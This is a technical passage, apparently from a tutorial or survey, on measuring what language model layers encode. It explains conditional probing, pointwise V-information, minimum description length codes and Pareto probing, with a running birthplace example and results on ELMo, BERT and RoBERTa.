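Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates why the distinction matters. The baseline, a probe on context-free word vectors, finds the right part of speech for 75% of the words in a sentence. It fails on words used in a less common way, such as "record", usually a noun, used as a verb. An imagined representation that encodes the part of speech of only those words scores 25%. Subtracting the baseline score gives −50 points, which suggests that the representation is worthless. But a probe given both the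 word vectors and the representation gets every word right, 25 points more than the baseline.

In the running example, suppose a linear probe with both the name and the hidden state at layer A has a loss of 0.4 bits. The hidden state then adds 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 bit to the name, not 0.9. The two results differ by

H_V(Y | *h*) − H_V(Y | B, *h*) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 bits

This is what the name adds to the hidden state. The hidden state determines the name in principle, but a linear probe can't recover all the surname cues from it. Subtraction counts those lost cues against the layer, whereas conditional probing gives them to both probes. Subtraction therefore measures how much more accessible birthplaces are at layer A than in the name, while conditional probing measures what layer A contributes once the name is available. That contribution is 71% of the 1.4 bits of headroom by conditional probing,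 compared with 64% by subtraction.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity helped probes more at ELMo's first layer than at its second. With linear probes and the input layer as the baseline, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity accounted for about half of it.

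The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Information about parts of speech, measured by subtraction, fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12. Measured by conditional probing, it fell only from 0.226 to 0.219. The word itself already supplied most of the information that the later layers lost. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern across layers.

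True conditional V-information is never smaller than the value from subtraction, because the second probe can always ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the estimates were 0.17 bits for conditional probing and 0.18 for subtraction, so differences of about 0.01 bits in these results are within the estimation error.

Conditional probing can still mislead when the data change. *How High Is 0.6?* tested it on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. When the reported results became noisier, the gain in R² from adding the hidden states to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear probe on the full input could have gained also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95. The smaller gain therefore reflected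 the noisier data rather than a failure of the model. Similarly, famous people's names may reveal more or less than obscure people's, so a researcher comparing the two groups needs to compare each group's conditional gain with the maximum possible gain for that group.

### Scores for single facts

V-information is an average, so it doesn't identify which people's birthplaces the probe can read. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced pointwise V-information (PVI) for single cases. If *g* is the best probe without an input and *g*′ the best probe with the hidden state,

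PVI(*h* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*h*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

In the running example, *g* assigns every country a probability of 1/4. If *g*′ assigns a person's true country a probability of 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.25) = 1.85 bits. A probability of 0.25 gives 0 bits, and 0.05 gives −2.3 bits. The average PVI over the people in the test set estimates the V-information for the whole population.

A negative PVI means that the probe gave the true value a lower probability with the hidden state than without it. If there are four equally common countries, the probe's prediction is then always wrong, because some other country must have received more than 1/4. The prediction can still be correct when some countries are more common than others. For example, if 60% of people were born in one country and the probe gives that country a probability of 0.55 for someone born there, the prediction is correct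 but the PVI is −0.13 bits.

PVI is useful for finding labelling errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues listed the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a grammaticality test and judged some of them to be mislabelled. In a birthplace data set, very low scores could point to a wrong record, two people with the same name, or someone whose surname suggests another country.

The scores are less reliable when the data contain little usable information. Scores from different models for the same examples correlated above 0.80 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on judging grammaticality, where V-information was lower. Before treating a single person's score as meaningful, a researcher should retrain the probe several times and check that the score is stable.

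Average PVI can also compare groups, such as people born in different countries, provided that the probe was trained on all the groups together. A group's average PVI differs from the V-information computed on that group alone. For people born in Sweden, that V-information would be zero, because they all share the same birth country and the probe would have nothing to predict.

A high PVI does not show that the model has stored the fact, because the probe may be using a cue in the name. The pointwise calculation also works for conditional probing. If a probe on the name alone gives Sweden a probability of 0.7 for someone named Svensson, and a probe on the name and the hidden state gives it 0.9, the hidden state adds only log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.36 bits.

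### Applications to the layers of language models

Recent studies have applied V-information to language models layer by layer, often with a fixed readout instead of a trained probe. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, gave Llama, Mistral and Gemma models passages containing the answer to a question, some of which contradicted what the model had learned in training. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output head (the last step that turns a hidden state into token probabilities) to every layer, to measure the probability of the passage's answer at each one.

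The answer was generally easier to read from the middle layers of the Llama models than from the final one, so some usable information had become less usable by the end of the network. Llama-2-7B scored 54.3% when it answered normally and 70.8% when it answered directly from its best layer. Amplifying the hidden state at a chosen layer fivefold raised the score to 75.0%, which supports this interpretation.

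Low scores at early layers are harder to interpret, because training fits the output head to the final layer only. A linear probe trained on an early layer might recover the fact even when the head does not. The head is also a single fixed function, which is not a family in the sense of Xu and colleagues, because there is no best member to choose and the function cannot ignore its input.

This explains some of the results in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024). Kim, Lamb and colleagues measured how much a passage helped a model predict the wording of a question about it. At each layer, they used the output head to find the average loss per token without the passage, subtracted the loss with it, and then summed the differences across all layers. The sum was better than the final layer's difference alone at identifying which questions could be answered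 from the passage.

However, the total was −6.8 for one question that the model answered correctly. True V-information can't be negative, but a fixed readout can do worse with the passage than without it. Summing over layers also counts the same information once for each layer that carries it, so the total is useful for ranking questions but doesn't measure how many bits the model holds. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) adapts this score to judge the reliability of sampled answers, and rescales it among the answers to each question because its size can vary between questions and models.

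For birthplaces, the logit lens would show how close the model is to outputting the country at a given layer. Measuring how accessible the country is to a linear probe requires training a probe at each layer.

### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that the researcher decides the result by choosing the probes. Layers A and B have equal V-information with linear probes, but B has more with the larger MLP, so the measure may seem to describe the researcher's preferences as much as the model.

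Hewitt replies that the probe family is a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. On this view, the two results are compatible. Weighted sums can extract equal amounts of information from both layers, while a particular kind of nonlinear function can extract more from B. Mutual information is the only measure that doesn't require choosing a family, and it can't distinguish the layers.

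The reply is convincing when the choice of family can be justified without reference to the scores, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend. Linear probes can be justified this way if the question is what the next layer can pick up in one step. Choosing an MLP with 512 hidden units over one with 128 is much harder to justify. In that case the researcher should report several sizes, since picking one after seeing the results would support the sceptic's objection.

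The definition of a linear probe family includes any limit on the size of its weights. Xu and colleagues derived their error bound for linear predictors with a fixed limit of this kind. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, which depends on the scale of the hidden states, as in Lee and colleagues' rescaling experiment. Reproducing a result therefore requires knowing the penalty and the scaling as well as the type of probe.

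The choice of family matters most for claims that information is absent. A high score for one family shows that it and any larger family can extract at least that much information, but a low score doesn't rule out that another family could extract more. Xu and colleagues tested this on representations trained to keep a neural network from predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender. On three data sets, the kind of network used in training could generally extract little about the attribute, but other kinds could extract more. A researcher who wants to show that a model doesn't reveal birthplaces would need to try many families, and could still miss one that can extract them.

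Even with a well-chosen family, V-information measures how much information the best probe in that family can extract, not how the model uses it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have one bit of V-information for the same family, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. This is possible because V-information does not depend on the systems' own predictions.

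V-information also doesn't measure how many examples it takes to find the best probe. Layers A and B both have 1.5 bits of V-information for the linear family, but one could need much more training data than the other.

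## Measuring the cost of learning the probe

Minimum description length (MDL) expresses that difference in bits. In this setup, a sender has the hidden states and birthplaces of the 8,000 training people, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender must transmit every birthplace without error in as few bits as possible. The number of bits is the codelength, and it is short when the hidden states make birthplaces easy to predict.

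If the sender and receiver already had the same trained probe, they could use its predictions to shorten the message. A standard result in information theory is that a label to which the probe gives probability *q* can be encoded in about −log₂ *q* bits. The message would then be as long as the probe's total loss, which is 8,000 × 0.5 = 4,000 bits at either layer. Without a probe, the sender could use the uniform code, which treats all four countries as equally likely and takes 2 bits per person, or 16,000 bits in total.

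But the receiver can't have the trained probe, because training it requires the labels, so the message also has to convey the probe, directly or indirectly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways of doing this for image classifiers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* applied two of them, the online code and the variational code, to probing.

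### The online code

The online code (also called the prequential code) never transmits the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the type of probe, its random starting weights, the training procedure and a division of the people into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
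3. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If block *j* ends at person *n*ⱼ, there are S blocks and K possible values, and *p*ⱼ is the probe trained on the first *n*ⱼ people, the codelength is

L_online = *n*₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ *p*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where *j* runs from 1 to S − 1 and *i* runs over the people in block *j* + 1.

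In the running example, suppose the blocks end at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people. The table gives the linear probe's loss per person on each block and the bits needed to send that block.

| People sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | nobody | 2.0, 2,000 | 2.0, 2,000 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 people | 0.8, 800 | 1.6, 1,600 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 2,000 people | 0.6, 1,200 | 1.1, 2,200 |
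| 4,001–8,000 | 4,000 people | 0.5, 2,000 | 0.6, 2,400 |
| Total bits | | 6,000 | 8,200 |

Both totals are far below the 16,000 bits of the uniform code, but layer B needs 2,200 bits more than layer A. After training on all 8,000 people, the probes are equally good, and each could encode the labels in 4,000 bits. Voita (2020), in a blog post about the method, interprets the rest of the codelength as the cost of the model:

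learning cost = online codelength − label cost under the fully trained probe

This gives 2,000 bits for layer A and 4,200 for layer B. Reaching the same final loss took more than twice as many bits at layer B. The first block accounts for 1,500 bits of each total, because the sender uses 2 bits per person there instead of 0.5. The difference comes entirely from the later blocks, which add 500 bits at A and 2,700 at B.

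A low learning cost can mean either that the fact is easy to learn or that there is nothing to learn, so it is hard to interpret without the total codelength. If every hidden state were a random vector, a well-regularised probe would still give each country a probability of 1/4 after training on everyone, so the codelength would be 16,000 bits and the learning cost would be zero.

Each block tests the probe on labels it has not been trained on. All prompts that mention the same person must be in one block, just as they must be on one side of a train-test split. What the probe learns then shortens the online code only if it carries over to new people, so no separate test set is needed.

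### Which final loss to subtract

Voita subtracts the fully trained probe's loss on the labels it was trained on. Until recently, the argument for calling the result a model cost was informal: the receiver ends up with both the labels and the probe, so the message must somehow have contained the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by proving that, on average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, using a code matched to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

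The proof requires the final model to give the training labels a probability at least as high as the chance of guessing them from the weights and the inputs. Yang and colleagues could not check this condition directly, but they expect it to hold when a model fits its training labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It can fail when the model fits poorly, or when it memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from the weights. The linear probe in the running example has a penalty and a training loss of 0.5 bits, which is well short of a near-perfect fit, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

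In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final model's loss on new data instead. Both versions give the same answer in the running example, where the training and test losses are equal, but they differ when a probe overfits. Suppose an unpenalised probe had a training loss of nearly zero but a test loss of 0.9 bits. Subtracting the training loss would attribute almost the whole message to learning, including the bits used for memorised birthplaces. Subtracting the test loss would remove 0.9 × 8,000 = 7,200 bits and leave only those that improved predictions for new people. Subtracting the test loss is therefore better for measuring how accessible a fact is.

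### The variational code

The variational code transmits the probe's weights explicitly. The simplest version would send each weight as a 32-bit number. A linear probe for four countries has 16,388 weights and constants, so this alone would take 524,416 bits, about 33 times as many as sending the birthplaces without a probe.

Most of those digits are unnecessary, because small changes to most weights hardly affect the predictions. The variational code therefore uses two probability distributions over the weights θ. The prior α, which the sender and receiver agree on before either has seen a label, describes which weights are plausible. The sender then fits the distribution β to the labels to describe which weights predict them well. β can be wide for a weight that has little effect on the predictions.

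The sender draws a set of weights from β, rounds them to a small step size ε, and transmits them with a code based on α. With *m* weights, this costs −log₂(α(θ)ε*ᵐ*) bits. The sender then uses the probe to transmit the labels. Once the receiver has the labels, they can repeat the sender's fitting procedure, recover β, and work out which random bits the sender used to draw θ. Those bits can carry some other message, so the sender gets back −log₂(β(θ)ε*ᵐ*) bits. This is called the bits-back argument. Subtracting the refund cancels ε and leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), whose average under β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The codelength is then

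L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises their sum.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is identical to the prior, the weight takes 0 bits to encode. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits. If the labels take 4,000 bits, the linear probe's weights can take at most 12,000 bits before the total code becomes longer than the uniform one. That is an average of 0.73 bits per weight, so most weights have to stay close to the prior.

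Voita and Titov used a prior that encourages removing whole neurons from the probe, so training also made the probe smaller. Its final size is a second indication of how complicated the relation between hidden states and labels is.

### How codelength relates to V-information

Let L(*i*) be the average loss on a new person after training on *i* people. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, pointed out that the expected online codelength is the sum of these losses, or the area under a curve of loss against training data. (With blocks, the curve becomes a staircase.) If training approaches the best probe in the family V as the data grow, L(*i*) approaches the conditional V-entropy. The average of a sequence that settles at a limit settles at the same limit, so

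L_online / *n* → H_V(Y | *h*)

Subtracting both sides from H_V(Y) shows that the saving per label tends to the V-information. With unlimited data, the measure therefore reduces to V-information, and the difficulty of learning the probe no longer matters.

With 8,000 people, learning the probe still adds a lot to the codelength. The codelength per person is 0.75 bits at layer A and 1.03 at layer B, compared with a V-entropy of 0.5 bits for both. If the sender then transmitted another 120,000 people at 0.5 bits each, the averages would fall to 0.516 and 0.533. The total for layer B would still be 2,200 bits longer, but averaged over 128,000 people, the difference would be very small.

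The average tends to 0.5 bits only if the first block becomes a negligible share of the data. If the sender always used the uniform code for the first eighth of the people, the average would tend to (1/8 × 2) + (7/8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69 bits.

### Results on ELMo

The first experiments in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* probed ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and on their control task, which gives each word type a random tag. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the training set had 950,028 labels. The table gives the part-of-speech result first and the control result second, with codelengths in kilobits (thousands of bits).

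| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7, 96.3 | 173, 302 | 163, 267 |
| 1 | 97.5, 91.9 | 96, 515 | 85, 470 |
| 2 | 97.3, 89.4 | 115, 717 | 103, 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Layer 0 represents each word without its context, which is enough to determine its random tag but not always its real one. The random tags are therefore more predictable from layer 0, as the accuracy indicates, although Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here. Codelength also reflects how hard the tags are to learn, and it is longer for the random tags because a probe has to learn them almost word by word.

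The codes also distinguish layers 1 and 2, which have nearly equal accuracy on the real task. Across five random seeds, the layer with the higher accuracy changed, but the two layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

The pruned probes show the same contrast between real and random tags. The next table gives the number of inputs, first hidden layer units and second hidden layer units left after pruning, from a starting size of 1,024–1,000–1,000.

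| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

The variational code found these sizes as part of training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try different sizes by hand.

Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy was higher on the control task for all but the two narrowest probes, while both codes were shorter for the real task with every probe. The online code varied only from 163 to 173 kilobits for real tags, but from 275 to 438 for random tags, so the choice of probe affected the size of the gap but not its direction.

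### Trained and untrained networks

A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. These experiments covered seven tasks and used a different probe and different data from the first set. The table shows the layer 1 results for four of the tasks, with the trained network first.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
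|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8, 95.7 | 192, 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4, 77.6 | 570, 1,081 |
| Named entities | 95.0, 93.5 | 27, 35 |
| Coreference | 92.9, 90.7 | 51, 65 |

For parts of speech, accuracy differs by only 2.1 points, but the untrained network's code is about 50% longer. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that probes on untrained networks need much more data. For named entities and coreference, the untrained network's code is a little under 30% longer.

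Comparisons between networks can depend on whether codelength is reported in bits or as a compression ratio. Voita and Titov concluded that the untrained network gained less than half as much from context as the trained one. They divided the uniform codelength by the measured one, and this ratio rose from 24.5 at layer 0 to 58.8 in the trained network and 38.5 in the untrained one. In bits, the untrained network gained more than half as much, saving 168 kilobits over layer 0 while the trained one saved 270. Blier and Ollivier define the compression ratio as the inverse, so smaller is better. Layer A in the running example has a ratio of 2.67 by Voita and Titov's definition and 0.375 by Blier and Ollivier's. Reporting the codelength in bits, along with the uniform codelength, avoids both problems.

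### Objections to the measure

**The variational code depends on an arbitrary prior, which the researcher chooses.** For the weight that took 3.3 bits to encode, a prior ten times as wide would raise the code length to 5.9 bits, even with the same hidden states and labels. The scale of the hidden states also affects the code length, just as it affects a weight penalty.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) proposes choosing the probe and prior with the highest evidence for each representation. The evidence is the probability that a probe and its prior give to all the labels together, averaged over every possible setting of the probe's weights. This method is closely related to MDL, since −log₂ of the evidence is a codelength, and the variational code's length is an upper bound on it.

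Across 28 tasks, random representations never outperformed trained ones, but the best probe varied. A linear probe was enough for random representations, while BERT sometimes did better with a nonlinear one, so a comparison that fixes one probe for everything can be misleading. Researchers can fairly choose the best setting afterwards if they count the bits the sender needs to tell the receiver which one was used. With 16 settings, this adds 4 bits, which is trivial compared with a difference of 2,200. The choice is still limited to the settings the researcher thought to include.

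The variational code can also be much longer than necessary. On MNIST handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier measured 22.2 kilobits with the variational code and 4.1 with the online code, compared with 199 for the uniform code. The close agreement between the variational and online codes on ELMo was therefore surprising. Voita and Titov tentatively attribute it to their different variational method. The online code is the safer default because it needs only an ordinary probe and no prior over weights.

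**The block sizes are arbitrary**, and they can greatly affect the length of the online code. If the running example had just two blocks, ending at 4,000 and 8,000 people, layer A would need 8,000 + 2,000 = 10,000 bits and layer B 8,000 + 2,400 = 10,400. The difference would shrink from 2,200 bits to 400, because the sender would use the uniform code for the first 4,000 people, on whom the layers differ most. Smaller early blocks fix this. As long as more training data doesn't raise the expected loss, dividing a block further can't make the expected code longer. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, starting at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount at each step. Yang and colleagues used 40 growing blocks. Codelengths are comparable only between runs with the same blocks.

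**The ranking of layers can change with the amount of data.** Whitney and colleagues computed the online code for ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 labels, it had the longest, at about 92,400 nats, against about 52,600 for layer 1 and 65,500 for layer 2. They consider it premature to choose a representation from a small data set, and propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a chosen target.

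The reversal is valid if the question is how accessible a fact is from a stated amount of data, because layer 0 was the easiest to learn from with 461 labels. But the result should then include the number of labels, and a claim about which layer makes a fact more accessible in general needs measurements at several data set sizes.

**Better test data could make the measure unnecessary.** Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, questioned the problem that MDL was meant to solve. They examined 17 data sets, including several from the second set of ELMo experiments, and found that many test items also occurred in the training data with a single label, so a probe could get them right by memorising them. Such items made up 97% of the test items in one part-of-speech data set and 71% in one for named entities, but only 3% in one for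 relations between nouns.

They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised copies. On that part-of-speech data set, an MLP probe scored 84% on BERT and 49% on the random copy. The reported drops in accuracy imply scores of about 97% and 83% before the removal, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35, and ordinary accuracy was now enough to tell the networks apart easily. The random copies lost more accuracy than the trained models on 11 of the 17 data sets.

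This is good evidence that repeated items hid much of the difference between trained and random networks. But repeated items don't explain every result, since a linear probe still did no better on BERT than on the random copy on a data set for resolving pronouns. The filtered part-of-speech test also kept only about 1,600 of 56,684 items. The random copies had no trained weights, whereas the untrained ELMo kept its trained embedding layer, which would make its scores closer to the full model's.

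Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that MDL is inherently better for comparing representations, though they say their paper is not a general criticism of MDL probes. They argue that for a simple probe with *p* parameters and *n* labels, the model's share of the codelength is approximately (*p*/2) log₂ *n*, which doesn't depend on the representation. But the labels' share does, and the approximation holds only when *n* is large relative to *p*. For the linear probe in the running example, the approximation gives about 106,000 bits, more than six times the uniform code, although the whole online code at layer A takes only 6,000 bits.

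For entity attributes, an entity-disjoint split already removes the repeated items, so there is one less reason to use MDL. MDL is still useful because probes at two layers can be equally accurate on new people even when one is harder to learn, as with layers A and B.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the online code, though mostly for other properties. *PolyPythias* (2025) tracks linguistic tasks through the training of language models of several sizes, with multiple random seeds. It reports the codelength relative to the codelength for random representations. This ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off after about 10,000. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes an MDL probe in its tests of explanations for how models use the text they receive. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos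 Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model of time series rather than language.

The closest case to an entity attribute is gender, which *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) studies using 396,347 biographies. The paper probes each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and other encoders for the gender of the person described, with randomly initialised copies as a baseline. In every model, gender was most compressible at the final layer. At a point shortly before that, it was more compressible in the random copy than in the trained model.

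A biography can reveal its subject's gender through pronouns and first names, so these probes may have detected gender from the text rather than from anything the model had stored about the person. The paper also defines compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform one. Under that definition, lower values would indicate more gender information, but the paper interprets higher values that way. Anyone reusing the numbers should check which definition the plots follow.

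No study appears to have used either code to measure an entity attribute in a current large language model. A researcher who does so for birthplaces will therefore have no published codelengths to compare with and will have to measure baselines in the same experiment.

### Computing the code in practice

For a linear attribute probe, the online code takes little more work than training one probe several times. The main choices are:

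1. **Order.** Shuffle the people once and use the same order for every layer and baseline. Donoway and colleagues note that the codelength depends on the order, so repeat the calculation with several shuffles and average.
2. **Blocks.** Start small and double. With 8,000 people, blocks could end at 125, 250, 500 and so on, which requires only six probes, plus one trained on everyone.
3. **Penalty.** A linear probe with 4,096 inputs will overfit badly on 125 people, so choose the penalty afresh at each step. Choose it by cross-validation on people already sent, because the receiver has no other labels.
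4. **Retraining.** Train each probe from scratch if possible. Yang and colleagues continued from the previous model to save time, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* updates one probe continuously while replaying older examples. These shortcuts are useful for large probes, but they make the result depend on more settings.
5. **Overconfidence.** Mix the probe's probabilities with a small share of the uniform distribution. With 1% uniform, no birthplace can cost more than 8.6 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to any label.
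6. **Baselines.** Compute the same code for the name baseline and for an untrained copy of the network.

The 2,200-bit difference in the running example is large compared with chance variation. If the loss varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the sum over the 7,000 people whose labels the probe encodes has a standard deviation of about 67 bits. The choice of people in the small early blocks adds more variation, which is another reason to repeat the shuffle.

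Random labels provide a strict test of the code itself. If the researcher gives each person a country independently and uniformly at random, the chance that a valid code saves *k* or more bits over the uniform code is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Saving even 20 bits out of 16,000 would be less than a one-in-a-million event, so it almost certainly means that labels have leaked between blocks. (This doesn't apply to control tasks in which words repeat, such as the one on ELMo.) Several other results also point to a faulty estimate:

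| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A block costs more than the uniform code | The probe is overconfident or has too weak a penalty |
| Loss rises as the training data grow | Unstable training, or people in an unshuffled order |
| The last block's loss is well below the test loss | The same people appear in several blocks |
| Learning cost is negative after subtracting the training loss | The final probe underfits |
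| Learning cost is negative after subtracting the test loss | The final probe has trained for too long |
| The variational code stays near the uniform code while the online code is short | The weights have collapsed to the prior |

Theory or experiment supports the two rows on negative learning costs. Three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on one set of images had negative values, and all three fitted even their training data poorly. Donoway and colleagues proved that their version of the measure cannot be negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. A slightly negative value in a single run can still be due to chance.

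## Plotting accuracy against probe capacity and training data

Layer B's codelength of 8,200 bits is a sum of losses that fell from 2 bits per person to 0.6. A layer whose loss dropped to 0.89 bits after 1,000 people and then stopped improving would have the same codelength but would be much less useful to someone with labels for 8,000 people. Accuracy and V-information have a similar weakness, because each score describes one kind of probe trained on one amount of data. Plotting the score against the probe's capacity or the number of training examples avoids this problem.

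### Ways to measure capacity

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Independent weighted sums that a linear probe uses | Has only three useful settings for four countries |
| Nuclear norm | Sum of the singular values of the weight matrix W | Depends on the scale of the hidden states |
| Hidden width | Units in an MLP's hidden layer | Has no value for a linear probe |
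| Input dimensions | Numbers the probe receives from each hidden state | Depends on how the researcher picks them |
| Accuracy on shuffled labels | Share of randomly shuffled training labels the probe can fit | Requires training every probe twice |

The singular values of the probe's weight matrix W measure how strongly it stretches hidden states along different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values and the nuclear norm is their sum, so singular values of 3, 1 and 0 give a rank of 2 and a nuclear norm of 4. Rank changes only in whole steps, but a penalty on the nuclear norm can restrict a probe gradually.

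The method of choosing dimensions can matter more than their number. Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.941 with five dimensions chosen for their relation to the labels, but only 0.929 with the 100 directions in which the hidden states varied most. The best type of probe can also change with the number of dimensions. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared probes for grammatical features on 10 to 768 dimensions. A probe based on normal distributions was the most accurate, except when it received many dimensions.

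A property can be predictable from a few dimensions and still require a nonlinear probe for the best accuracy. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) looked for the smallest subspace from which an MLP could predict grammatical features. Even with no limit on their rank, linear probes generally did slightly worse than the MLPs.

### The Pareto frontier

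Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argued that choosing probes only for accuracy or only for simplicity leads to meaningless comparisons. Choosing only for accuracy brings back the problem with mutual information, which depends on the text and not on the model, while choosing only for simplicity favours the input in which the easiest cue is most explicit.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under this frontier. It requires an upper limit on complexity, because otherwise the area would be infinite. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

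For each language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with different penalties on the nuclear norm and 50 with different limits on rank. The representations included BERT's hidden states, fastText vectors and one-hot codes, which only identify the word. In all five languages, the simplest probes were most accurate with one-hot codes. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot codes gave higher accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm.

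The main reason is that a word usually determines its own part of speech. A lookup table of training labels was 72% to 87% accurate, and a very simple probe can do little more than that kind of lookup. But the measure of complexity may also have favoured the one-hot codes. Training adjusted the vectors for these codes along with the probe, while all the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm covers only W, so training could keep W small by making those vectors large.

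Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing needs harder tasks. When probes had to work out the full grammatical structure of English sentences, and complexity was measured by accuracy on shuffled labels, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also had the highest hypervolume in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi.

Predicting birthplaces on an entity-disjoint split is hard in the same sense. A one-hot code for each person would score about 25% at any probe capacity, because the probe never trains on the test people's codes. A one-hot code for each surname could do much better, since some people in the two sets share surnames. With a very simple probe, the surname code might even score higher than the hidden state, which mixes the surname with everything else the model has computed.

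A low score at low capacity is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. The researcher should also plot a curve for the name baseline and find the capacity at which the hidden state starts to outperform it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that later layers predicted facts much better than input embeddings, but that comparison used only probes of rank 512. The gap could be smaller or larger at rank 5.

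### Counting capacity in bits

Another way to put different kinds of probe on one scale is to count the bits needed to write down their parameters. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) uses this count to compare MLP probes with subnetwork probes. A subnetwork probe sets some of the language model's own weights to zero so that the remaining network performs the task. Each weight, or group of weights, has a mask, where 1 keeps it and 0 removes it. During training, the masks can also take values in between so that gradient descent can adjust them, and a penalty pushes them towards zero.

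Each mask counts as one bit. Cao and colleagues applied masks to 72 matrices in BERT, each with 768 rows and columns. Masking whole matrices takes 72 bits, masking neurons takes 55,296, and masking individual weights takes about 42 million. For the MLP probes, they varied the rank of the hidden layer and counted either 1 or 32 bits per parameter, as lower and upper bounds.

The subnetworks were more accurate at every complexity, even against the lower bound. For parts of speech and sentence structure, they remained accurate with only 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. But these totals leave out the classification layer that both kinds of probe also train. For 17 parts of speech, that layer has about 13,000 weights, so the true complexity of the smallest subnetwork probe is far more than 72 bits.

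Counting bits is still useful because the number of bits in a probe limits how much it can memorise. If everything else is fixed, 72 masks can store at most 72 bits about the training labels, enough for the birthplaces of 36 people in the running example. Storing the birthplaces of all 8,000 people would take 16,000 bits, which masks on neurons could hold.

Masks on neurons gave mixed results in a comparison with random networks. For named entities, the subnetwork scored 87.9 on BERT and 30.8 on a copy with all its weights reset, while the MLP scored 84.8 and 53.3. A higher score on BERT and a lower one on the reset copy are what one would want from a probe that finds information without learning the task itself. But for parts of speech, the subnetwork also scored slightly higher than the MLP on the reset copy (71.5 against 69.2).

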